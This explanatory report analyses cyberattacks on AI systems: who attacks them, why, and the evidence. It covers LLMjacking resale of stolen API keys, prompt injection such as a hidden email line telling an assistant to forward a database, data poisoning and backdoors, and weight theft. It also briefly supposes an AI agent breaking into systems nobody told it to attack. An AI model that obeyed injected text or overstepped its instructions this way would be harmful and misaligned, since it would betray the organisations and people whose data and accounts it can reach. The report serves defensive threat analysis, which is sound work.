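# Cybersecurity attacks on AI systems in large organisations and defence bodies: who attacks and why

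## AI systems as targets: their parts, their attackers and the evidence

An AI system is a model together with the data, software, computers, accounts and tools that make it usable. Companies use such systems to answer customers, write code and forecast demand, and armed forces use them too. These systems attract thieves, spies and saboteurs, as any valuable computer system does, but they also contain new things to steal, such as model weights, which are files of numbers that are very expensive to produce, and metered accounts on which a stranger can run up an enormous bill overnight.

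*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts AI systems into two families. Predictive systems classify and forecast, for example by reading road signs or scoring loans. Generative systems produce text, images or code, and include the large language models (LLMs) behind chat assistants. In March 2025 most industrial applications were still predictive.

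### AI as a target and AI as a tool

Attacks on AI systems are different from attacks that use AI, though news about hacking often mixes them up. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, treats them separately. One of its examples of AI as a tool is a script that criminals planned to use on a mass scale. The script got around the two-factor login of a popular administration program through a flaw that the program's makers did not know about. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the script, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. The attack would have harmed the people running that program, not an AI system.

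Google's discussion of AI as a target describes how criminals compromised LiteLLM, software that companies use to connect their programs to several LLM providers. This was an attack on AI systems whether or not the criminals used AI themselves.

Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them can overlap. Someone who steals a company's access to a model and uses it to write malware has attacked one AI system in order to attack somebody else. This report covers the theft, and considers the malware only as evidence of the thief's purpose.

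### Between a question and its answer

An engineer at an aircraft parts maker might ask the company's in-house AI assistant which suppliers delivered late this spring and what the delays cost.

A user's question first reaches the company's own software, which adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and saves a copy of everything. These stored prompts and transcripts are worth stealing because people paste contracts, source code and sometimes passwords into an assistant. A thief with a year of transcripts learns what the firm is working on and what worries it. Techzine's report on Google's September 2026 findings lists prompts among the things attackers have stolen in sectors such as health care, media and government.

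Next the software searches the purchasing database and the engineer's mailbox for facts. It does this through connectors, small programs that link the model to other systems. An attacker who gains control of these connected tools can read whatever the assistant is allowed to read, and can also send mail or place orders if the assistant has permission to do so. A model that takes actions through tools in this way is an AI agent.

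The software then sends the whole bundle to a model. Many companies rent one, either from its developer or from an inference provider, a company that runs models for other companies. Inference providers handle their customers' prompts, so a break-in at one can expose many customers at once. The software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that gives it access to a paid service and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the manufacturer's expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Attackers can also steal computing power from companies that rent computers to run models themselves. SiliconANGLE describes an attacker who used an exposed access token to start high-performance graphics processors on the victim's account.

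The model calculates its answers using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without paying the owner or being monitored by them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so they are secret only if a company has trained the model further on its own material. Suppose the manufacturer trained it on ten years of repair reports. A thief who copies this training data gets confidential records, and a saboteur who alters it can change the assistant's later answers. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system in which data from daily use flows back into training. If a company works that way, what outsiders type into the assistant may later change the model.

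Attackers can also steal know-how from companies that develop their own models. RAND, a US research institute, points out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to protect than a file of model weights.

Software components connect these parts, and many are free packages maintained by people outside the organisation. An attacker who inserts malicious code into a popular package gains access to systems at every company that installs it, along with any keys left exposed there. In May, Google judged that the most advanced models had remained highly resilient to direct compromise and that attackers were increasingly targeting the connecting software instead. Google sells such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the LiteLLM case is consistent with it.

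### The main types of attack

The simplest attack is theft of access. Security companies use the term LLMjacking for using another party's paid access to a language model, usually through stolen keys or cloud accounts. Sysdig, a cloud security company, also applies it to the use of model servers that their owners have left open to the internet. The word echoes cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

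Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier could hide a line in an email telling the manufacturer's assistant to forward the purchasing database. This works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Kiribuchi and colleagues link prompt injection to six of the eleven kinds of harm in their guide, more than any other attack they list. These harms range from leaked data to a takeover of the whole system.

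Two older attacks, data poisoning and evasion, make a model err. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns, so the damage is done before anyone uses the model. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, such as an image, so that an unaltered model misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues mention vision systems that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, and cars that swerved into oncoming lanes. Such errors would matter to an army that relies on image recognition.

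Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap models from large ones, and Google offers tools for it. When it is done without permission, it is called model extraction. The technique can be identical, and the copier may never break into anything, since ordinary-looking questions from a paying account are enough.

A supply-chain attack reaches many victims by compromising software or a supplier they all rely on. The compromise of LiteLLM was one.

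Kiribuchi and colleagues deliberately leave conventional intrusions out of their list because they assume that a company already has normal protection against them. The list therefore does not include the theft of a model's weights by someone using an administrator's password. This is sensible in a guide to what is specific to AI, but it makes the guide a poor description of what attackers do, because a stolen password often gets them what they want.

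### Who attacks

State intelligence services want secrets and lasting access, and they can be patient. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that one group kept access to some research networks for more than a year. Suspected members of the group later ran their own model on victims' computers. Criminals want money, which they can get from an AI system by selling access, selling data or demanding a ransom.

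Rival companies want a model as good as the leader's for less than the leader spent. Google says in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) that it often has to stop private firms around the world from extracting its models, and it calls such extraction corporate espionage. As of February 2026, it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models (the most advanced ones) or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and usually state-backed groups.

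Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access. They may act for money, for a new employer, for a foreign government or out of a grudge. Activists want to draw attention to a cause or stop something they oppose, and a secret attack brings little publicity.

Security researchers break into systems to get their flaws fixed. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks uploaded a poisoned model to Google's Vertex AI platform and found they could use it to copy out all the other fine-tuned models in the same project. They told Google, which repaired the flaw. A criminal could have taken the same steps, and before the researchers reported the flaw, the logs could have looked the same in either case.

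The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent acting outside its instructions. Such an agent might break into another system to help it finish its task, though nobody told it to. If a person sends an agent to attack, the person is the attacker and the agent is a tool. The usual human motives do little to explain an attack that nobody ordered, so investigators have to look at the agent's task, its record of its own reasoning and how its developers trained it.

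These classes of attacker overlap. An insider can sell to a rival, and a state can hire criminals. Google reports that the group behind the LiteLLM attack made its money through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs, so the people who stole the keys were not necessarily the people who extorted the victims.

### Judging who did it, and why

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an attack, usually given with a level of confidence. Investigators look for intrusions that share tools, servers and habits, and group those they attribute to one actor into a threat cluster. Google labels clusters it has not yet fully identified with "UNC" and a number. UNC6780, for example, calls itself TeamPCP and has claimed responsibility for the LiteLLM attack. Such claims help with attribution, but criminals can exaggerate what they have done.

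When Google writes of a "suspected PRC-nexus threat actor", it means that its analysts suspect some tie to China, which does not necessarily mean that Beijing ordered the attack. An analyst may also be fairly sure that one cluster carried out two break-ins but less sure which country the cluster works for, and a headline about "Chinese hackers" hides this difference in confidence.

Investigators infer an attacker's motive separately from the attacker's identity, and they can get the motive right without learning a name. They look first at what the attacker took, then at what the attacker did with it. A ransom note can be strong evidence of a financial motive. SiliconANGLE reports that a group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a health-care organisation and threatened to publish both unless it was paid. Without the threat, the same theft would have looked like industrial espionage.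 Court testimony comes closest to a direct statement of motive, but the people who give it have a lot at stake in how they describe events.

A stolen API key shows how far one act can stretch. Say that the aircraft-parts maker's key leaks and somebody starts using it.

The thief may be a reseller. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that access went to people a provider had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. The logs would then probably show many users asking unrelated questions at all hours, perhaps through a proxy, a relay that lets customers share one key. Or the thief may want free use of a model, a motive Sysdig also found, and the traffic would look like one person's hobby. The thief may also be a spy. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that a key may be tied to a company's custom models, internal prompts or sensitive data. In that case, the logs would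 show only a few careful questions about the repair reports.

The same stolen key can serve more than one motive. A thief who sells it to an intelligence service acts for money, while the buyer acts for secrets. Heavy use is also weak evidence of motive, since spies need computing power too. The suspected operators in eSecurity Planet's account ran their model on victims' machines partly to avoid monitoring by commercial AI services. The thefts that companies discover will overrepresent resellers, because resellers run up noticeable bills, while a spy who adds four dollars may never be detected.

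### Where the evidence comes from

Every source on these attacks has a blind spot of this kind, and each has its own.

- Threat models are experts' reasoning about who could attack what, such as the RAND study behind Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identifies 38 routes of attack. They lean towards what is possible, which may be far from what anyone bothers to do.
- Incident investigations start with a victim who noticed something and called for help. Sugue's figures come from casework of this sort by Google and its incident-response arm, Mandiant, and victims who keep silent never enter it.
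- Service logs record what happened on one provider's service, and the provider decides which of the accounts it caught to make public.
- Court files cover only people whom somebody could name and bring before a judge, and both sides argue to win.
- Official assessments may rest on secret sources that outsiders cannot check, and defence bodies have good reason to hide their own losses.
- Decoy servers, or honeypots, are fake exposed systems that researchers set up to record whoever attacks them. They mostly catch people who scan the internet for anything open, and the counts mislead easily: Techzine reported 35,000 attack sessions in a campaign that involved three connected actors.
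- Surveys depend on what respondents noticed, what they will admit and what they call an attack.
- Tests, in which researchers attack a system themselves, show what works and reveal nothing about whether anyone else wants to try it.

Commercial interest affects the whole list, because much of the published material comes from companies that sell protection. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces new threat findings and advertises Google's AI defence product on the same page. That does not make the findings false, and these companies often have the best view of the threats. But a company that sells protection has little reason to report that a threat is rare.

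Public databases do not yet fill the gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones and notes that many attacks go unreported. The largest it describes, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. That database covers harms of every sort, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and its field for the attacker's intent is optional. Most entries contain only the basic facts, so they can't be used to count how often each motive occurs.

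Collections of attacks differ on which parts of an AI system attackers target most. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset based on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems, in which 53.6% exploited weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and only 11.2% in the system's deployment. Google's investigators, by contrast, found that attackers broke through the software around the models but not the models themselves. These findings probably conflict less than they appear to, because a catalogue of ways to fool machine learning will contain many attacks on models, while investigators mostly see the break-ins they are called in to examine.

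## What threat models predict about who attacks what

The simplest threat model assumes that attackers weigh what they might gain against what the attempt will cost them. On that assumption, somebody attacks when

p·V − c − L > 0

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to this attacker, c is the cost of the attempt, and L is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how much it would hurt. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

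| Attack | p | V | c | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal steals an API key | 0.2 | $10,000 | $200 | $100 | +$1,700 |
| Criminal steals model weights | 0.005 | $20 million | $1 million | 0 | −$900,000 |
| State steals the same weights | 0.005 | $1 billion | $1 million | 0 | +$4 million |

A criminal and a state trying to steal a model's weights face the same defences and the same odds, and differ only in V, the value of the weights to the attacker. A criminal has to find a buyer for a well-known stolen file, while a state can secretly run the model itself for as long as it likes. At these odds, the file would have to be worth more than $200 million to a criminal for the theft to be profitable.

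*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses nearly the same expression, without the penalty, in simulations of attackers and defenders. An attack is then no longer profitable once the defender blocks more than 1 − c/V of attempts. For the key thief, that threshold is 98%. Cheap attacks on things of moderate value are therefore very hard to discourage.

Many attacks also have more than one victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Suppose a malicious software package costs $50,000 to prepare and each company that installs it yields an average of $500 in saleable keys. The attacker loses $25,000 if 50 companies install it and makes $450,000 if 1,000 do. A popular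 free component can therefore be a better target than any single company that uses it.

The formula doesn't cover every attacker. Carlini and colleagues apply theirs only to attackers who want money, and they point out that others act from curiosity or ideology, or for national security. Those motives can't be priced in dollars, and if V can take any value to account for them, the formula will fit every attack after the fact. The formula fits insiders better. For an engineer who can already open the file of weights, c is close to zero and p is high, so the main deterrent has to be L (prison, a ruined career). The formula doesn't fit an AI agent that breaks into something nobody told it to attack.

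### RAND's five levels of attacker

Moving beyond invented numbers requires some idea of what different attackers can do. The most widely used scale is from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
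| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

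The levels differ in access and capabilities as well as money. An OC3 group brings its own attack servers but starts with no access to the target. An OC4 operation can draw on a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications, and can use human agents as well as software. RAND put insiders in OC3, although they have far less money than a crime syndicate, because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping is reasonable for planning defences, but it combines people with very different motives.

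RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to score how feasible each of the 38 routes to a model's weights would be for attackers at each capability level. It assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes looked infeasible for attackers below OC4. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scores are least certain for the strongest attackers, where weight theft matters most.

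Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker levels. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, describing it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In the formula, reaching SL3 lowers p for criminals but leaves it fairly high for states.

The scale measures resources and does not estimate V or L. It classifies operations, not organisations, so an intelligence service that logs in with a leaked password has run a very cheap operation, whatever the service's budget. The $1 million weight theft in the first table sits at the top of the OC3 range, so a large criminal gang could afford to try it but is deterred because it would expect to lose more than it gained.

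RAND also warned against using list prices to estimate the attacker's cost, c. A state that has already built its tools and trained its people pays much less for one more attack than the full cost of developing that ability. If the state's attempt added only $100,000 to its costs, its expected gain would rise from $4 million to $4.9 million.

Since 2024, RAND and others have extended the list of things to protect but kept the same attacker levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the scale to the know-how behind AI progress and lists 44 ways attackers could obtain it. Several of these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, and the experts consulted for the report judged them feasible even for OC1 attackers. They include using exposed passwords and keys, exploiting misconfigured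 systems, tricking employees and tampering with shared software.

The same report compares the value of stolen weights and stolen training methods. Weights are useful at once, while a training method can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to build models. A criminal gang has none of these, though it could sell the method to somebody who does. So V for know-how should be high for rival developers and for states with an AI industry, and low for nearly everyone else.

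*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's highest security level into specific controls, written as additions to a widely used US government catalogue. *AI Integrity* (2026) adapts RAND's upper levels to attackers who want to tamper with a model rather than steal it, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor. A saboteur may value a model that is worthless to a thief, such as an open-weight model that a ministry has adopted.

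There is less research on L. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants ranked what would most improve AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but this measure is a job for governments. In the invented example, an expected penalty above $4 million would deter the state. If the victim's government had a 2% chance of identifying the thief and retaliating, the retaliation would have to cost the attacking state more than $200 million.

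### Cheap methods first

Much academic research on attacking AI concerns evasion, in which an attacker calculates changes to an input that push the model towards a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the model's inner workings can do this by computing a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would shift the output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers outside the laboratory use simple tactics instead. An attacker who can reach the same goal in two ways will choose the one that takes fewer resources, and won't attack if both take too many.

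Apruzzese and colleagues looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database and found no incident that came from calculated inputs. They then obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a small number of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

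This evidence is limited because the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A very good calculated attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not have been in the sample. In a 2023 talk about the paper, the researchers conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in its title.

The evidence for their point about costs is stronger. Researchers usually measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied purely on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last, so the query count left out the human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on such attacks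 from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on how to report security incidents involving AI agents, repeat the argument that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and one other study as evidence, so their paper is weaker confirmation than it appears. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, rely on the same work. Writing from Sandia, a US national laboratory, they add that an intruder already inside a network can sabotage an AI system by slowing it down, flooding it with false alarms or altering the model's files directly, which leaves little need to fool the model.

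Attackers still have reason to target models when that is the easiest option. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack on the model that takes only a few sentences of ordinary language. Calculated evasion could also be the easiest route for an attacker who wants the model to make an error and can't get into the network, such as an army trying to hide vehicles from an enemy's image recognition. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reach a similar position from the defender's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They find that some of these threats justify the expense of a hardened model, but many don't, because an attack is unlikely or a simpler defence exists.

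### What happens when AI lowers the costs

These predictions assume that the costs of attacks stay roughly the same, but Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will change them. Until recently, criminals could attack a few rich targets carefully or millions of ordinary ones crudely, because careful work needed people. A language model can do some of that careful work on every victim. It can also look for simple flaws in software too obscure for human attackers to have bothered with, which includes many of the small programs that connect models to company data.

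AI also raises V for some kinds of stolen data. Carlini and colleagues used language models to search half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with under 70% correct. The language models cost more to run, but still only $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. A thief with a year of transcripts from a company's AI assistant could search them the same way.

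In *Mako* (2026), an agent attacked 104 practice websites at a cost of about $4.61 for each one it solved. Real companies are harder to attack, but if an automated attempt costs $5 and the thief expects no punishment, trying to steal a $10,000 key breaks even at a one in 2,000 chance of success. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that an attacker who can try everywhere can tolerate a very low success rate.

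If AI cut every attack cost (c) in the first table by 90%, the key thief's expected gain would rise only slightly, from $1,700 to $1,880, while the criminal weight thief would go from losing $900,000 to breaking even. Cheaper attacks should therefore matter most where an attack was previously just short of worthwhile. In practice the cut would be uneven, because some routes to a developer's weights involve bribing an employee or getting into a building, and an AI agent doesn't make those much cheaper.

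Evidence on how much AI has helped attackers is mixed. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and that of technically skilled participants by 5. But the trial used 2025 models, which newer ones have overtaken, and it tested people using AI as a helper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used no more techniques than many middling attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent strung the techniques together.

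It is also unclear which attackers gain most from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, several of them defined by RAND's levels, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. AI available at the time raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine, but did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. They advise against using the exact figures, and for most scenarios the estimates of AI's effect came from language models simulating experts.

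### Four predictions

These arguments are only useful if they could turn out to be wrong. They lead to four predictions about attacks on AI systems.

1. **Criminals take access, computing power and data, and leave the weights of leading models to states.** Several confirmed cases of gangs stealing such weights to sell or run them would refute this. A ransom is a partial exception, because V is then whatever the owner will pay to keep the file private, and the extortionists who took a health-care organisation's model needed no other buyer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That fits the half about criminals but does little for the half about states, since a competent state thief would leave no public case. RAND does count one leak of a leading model, arguably two.

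2. **Rival companies copy models by questioning them and seldom break in.** A company has an address, assets and managers whom a court can reach, so L is much higher for burglary than for breaking a service's terms of use. The prediction fails if court files and investigations show companies regularly paying for intrusions, or hiring a competitor's staff to carry files out.

3. **Stolen credentials, tampered software and plain-language prompt injection far outnumber calculated attacks on models.** This should hold for states too, at least on the way in. Investigators could refute it by finding calculated inputs in a substantial share of real incidents. Success in a laboratory would not count.

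4. **As AI makes attempts cheaper, attackers spread out to smaller organisations and more obscure AI software.** If attackers adopt agents widely and still hit the same large companies through the same popular products, then the cost of an attempt was never what held them back.

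## Criminal cases: stealing paid access to AI models

LLMjacking fits the prediction that criminals will steal access to AI models rather than the models themselves. Since 2024 it has grown into a trade in which some people steal access, others pool and resell it, and customers pay by the month. Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant published a major investigation of the trade, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, on 2 November 2026.

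### From a lost key to a subscription

Many thefts begin when developers leave API keys in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and thieves collect them. However, *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that in Google's cases, thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen credentials for a cloud account. Companies use these accounts to rent computers, storage and software from firms such as Amazon. A cloud account is often worth more to a thief than a single API key, because with enough permissions the thief can switch on AI models that the victim never ordered and issue new keys for them.

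One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users. Visitors unknowingly handed over a live login to a real AI service, which the group could use without their passwords or the codes from their phones. The same group also got into a victim's systems through a badly configured key that belonged to a piece of software, then gave itself permission to use AI models. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this victim's charges quickly passed $100,000.

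Thieves sometimes look specifically for AI projects. Sysdig investigated a break-in where the attackers searched for storage folders with names typical of AI tools and found working keys in folders the victim had left public. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* dates the case to November 2025. The attackers gained full control of the victim's Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes and used its AI models and graphics processors.

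After taking a key, a thief checks that it works. The group that collected keys from GitHub did this with requests so small that they cost almost nothing, and the victim's detection tools missed them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers stocked with fake Amazon credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days in August and September, one operator took 53 of these credentials and tried each one within ten seconds on the cheapest text-generating model in Amazon's AI service.

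Working keys then go to resellers, whose services Google calls "LLM mixers". A mixer is a relay that holds many stolen keys, uses one of them to pass each customer's request to a model, and tracks each customer's usage. The customer never needs to see a key. The company that runs the model sees a request from the victim's account, which hides the customer's identity.

This arrangement lets criminals specialise. Google found that some concentrate on breaking in while others run the mixers. Those who steal keys can leave finding customers to resellers, who don't need to know how to break in.

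### The cases that Google's responders handled

The victims who called in Mandiant were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. They used several cloud and AI providers, so the problem is not limited to Google's customers. None were defence bodies or European companies, but this is weak evidence that thieves avoid them, because the group includes only firms that called in Mandiant.

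Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access. In some cases, the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Google's own one-line summary puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so $1 million is probably the top of the range and not a typical loss.

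Several of the victims had never activated the AI services that the thieves ran up bills on. In those cases, the thieves wanted a cloud account that could be billed for models, so even a bank with no AI systems can be a victim of LLMjacking. Attackers who commit this kind of crime often want somebody else's credit with an AI provider, so asking which AI systems they prefer slightly misses their motive.

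Large organisations are especially attractive to these thieves because their accounts are more likely to have high spending limits, and an extra few thousand dollars is easier to miss among their other cloud charges. But thieves who gather whatever keys they find in public code don't choose specific victims, so who gets robbed depends heavily on who leaked a key.

Muncaster also quotes Google's description of the thieves as "a diverse set" of financially motivated groups. Reselling access by subscription is good evidence of that motive, because people seldom do it for any other reason. Sugue reports that one attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the intrusion was costing, which suggests the attacker was not a casual user.

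Some break-ins may have aims besides money. Some thieves used the models for their own operations. Intruders also searched the victims' private code and databases for more passwords, and created hidden accounts so they could return. Morin (2026) points out in *LLMjacking* that buyers of stolen access may have their own plans for the victim's systems. A company that treats LLMjacking purely as a billing problem could pay the bill and replace one key while the intruder still has access.

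### Who pays for a $60 subscription

Jet Night, the best-documented mixer, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, which it says gives access to the leading models. Google believes that it runs on stolen keys. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) adds that Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to having outages, and that Google thinks these happen when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys. That inference is reasonable, but a legitimate reseller can have outages too.

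In one incident linked to Jet Night, somebody made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in less than eight hours. Google also found that Jet Night had passed nearly $1 million in model costs to a victim company. Rounding the bill up to $1 million, and treating these as the same event, gives:

- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 requests = $2 a request
- 500,000 requests ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 17 requests a second
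- $1,000,000 ÷ $60 ≈ 16,700 monthly subscriptions

There were more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. No one person could type that fast, so the traffic must have come from automated programs, many customers sharing the stolen access, or both.

The figure of $2 per request is less certain. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $2 would buy 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel. An average this high is possible because programs that write code can send a lot of text with each request, but an ordinary chat message costs far less. Antipov describes the requests and the bill as part of one episode, while Sugue gives them as separate examples. If the bill built up over several days, it covered more than those 500,000 requests and the average cost was below $2. That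 would better fit Google's description of charges of $100,000 a day and totals of $1 million.

However long this one victim's bill took to build up, Jet Night would have needed to sell somewhat more than 16,000 one-month subscriptions to cover it. If it had sold 1,000, it would have taken in $60,000, and the victim would have lost almost $17 for every dollar Jet Night received.

The size of the bill is therefore a poor guide to how much the thieves earn. In the formula for an attacker's expected gain, V is the money that access brings in on the black market, which may be a small fraction of what the victim pays. A thief will cause a million dollars of damage to earn a few thousand, since somebody else bears the loss. This is also why the plan can be "unlimited". Heavy use costs an honest reseller money, but it costs a mixer nothing until the key stops working.

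The victim gets the bill first. If the AI provider cancels it, the provider bears the cost of the computing instead. Either way, the reseller keeps the $60 that the subscriber paid.

### How the trade grew

Sysdig first documented LLMjacking in May 2024, when attackers mostly used models that the victim had already switched on. By September, Sysdig had seen attackers trying to activate models themselves, so they no longer needed to find a victim who used AI.

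Sysdig monitored the use of stolen credentials on Amazon's AI service and counted more than 85,000 requests over several months. On 11 July 2024, 61,000 of them arrived within three hours, or almost six a second. In the later case linked to Jet Night, requests arrived about three times as fast. The comparison is rough, because each figure describes only one burst of activity, but it suggests that very heavy use of stolen access within a few hours was not new by 2026.

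In 2024 Sysdig estimated that a thief could run up charges of more than $46,000 a day using one of Anthropic's older models, and over $100,000 with a newer one. Google's more recent figure of more than $100,000 in a day is for charges that victims actually received.

Attackers were already reselling access in 2024, when Sysdig found them using relays to hide and share stolen credentials. Early in 2026 researchers described a campaign they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which Morin calls the first such operation with a clear marketplace and an identified operator. The sellers advertised on Telegram and Discord and took payment through PayPal and in cryptocurrency. They got some of their access without stolen keys, through AI servers that the owners had left open to the internet.

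Google now expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking. Mining cryptocurrency drains a victim's resources gradually, while running an expensive model can use $100,000 of computing before the next working day. The forecast is plausible if customers are willing to pay for the access, but the published cases don't show how many customers there are.

By late 2026, thieves were also using stolen access to AI models to steal more access. *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded this with decoy servers that imitated AI chat services. Between 3 October and 5 November, AI agents built with ARTEX, a free security-testing tool, mistook the decoys for real models and sent them requests. Each request included the earlier conversation, so Amazon could read the agents' instructions, the tools they had used and their notes on the campaigns' progress.

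The main aim in these records was to steal API keys for AI models. The agents sorted what they found into leads, working keys, and keys whose remaining balance and other details they had confirmed. The operators then added stolen keys to their own relay, which supplied the models that the agents used to look for more keys. According to Heaton, the agents rated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value.

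This evidence of motive is unusually direct because Amazon had the instructions themselves. But a decoy that looks like a free AI model will mostly catch attackers looking for one, so key thieves are probably a smaller share of all attackers who use agents than of those in Amazon's records.

Amazon judged with medium confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible, partly because the prompts were in simplified Chinese and the machines were set to Chinese time. Neither clue points to the Chinese government. Other agents in the records tried to get past a cryptocurrency exchange's identity checks with faked video, and failed every time. These attempts look much more like crime than espionage.

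Amazon found that the attackers used known techniques, but with more speed and persistence. Stolen access also matters for the argument that AI will make attacks cheaper. If an automated attempt costs $5 in model use and the attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner is billed and the attacker pays almost nothing.

### Why people buy stolen access

The obvious reason to subscribe to a mixer is the low price, which may save a heavy AI user hundreds of dollars a month. Some subscribers may not know that the access is stolen. David noticed many offers of "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month on the discussion site Reddit. Such offers look suspicious, but the price alone doesn't prove that a seller is using stolen keys.

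Sysdig's 2024 study gives a rare view of what users did, because Sysdig could read some of their prompts. About 95% involved role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual. Other users wanted help with smaller tasks, including one who asked a model to solve the last part of a puzzle for a perfect score.

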